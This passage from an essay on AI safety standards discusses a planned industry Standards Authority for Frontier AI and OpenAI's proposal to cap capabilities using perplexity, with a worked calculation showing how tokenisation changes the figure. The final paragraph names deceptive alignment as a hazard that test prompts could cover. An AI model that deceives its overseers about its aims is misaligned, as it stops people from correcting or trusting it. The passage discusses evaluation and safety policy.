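Companies are preparing to write rules like these themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that its planned work includes incident reporting, support for outside testing before release and accreditation of auditors. Some people in the industry fear that the rules could shut out competitors, especially developers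 of open models. Three companies can agree on a reporting form quickly, but without the broad consensus that gives an international standard its authority.

A limit on capability would be much harder to standardise. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with companies having to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has *N* pieces, called tokens, and the model gives the correct token at position *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ:

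perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but the number also depends on how a company divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, e⁻²⁶⁰⁰. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, their perplexities are 7.4 and 13.5.

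A standard could fix the text and measure uncertainty per character, which would remove that difference. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at planning a cyberattack while its perplexity stayed the same. A perplexity limit would therefore have the same weakness as a fixed mean average precision for stop signs.

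For now, a standard modelled on UL 4600 seems more realistic. Its prompts could cover hazards such as help with weapons and deceptive alignment. The committee could add prompts after each serious incident and set numerical limits only where the records showed that a measurement predicted harm.
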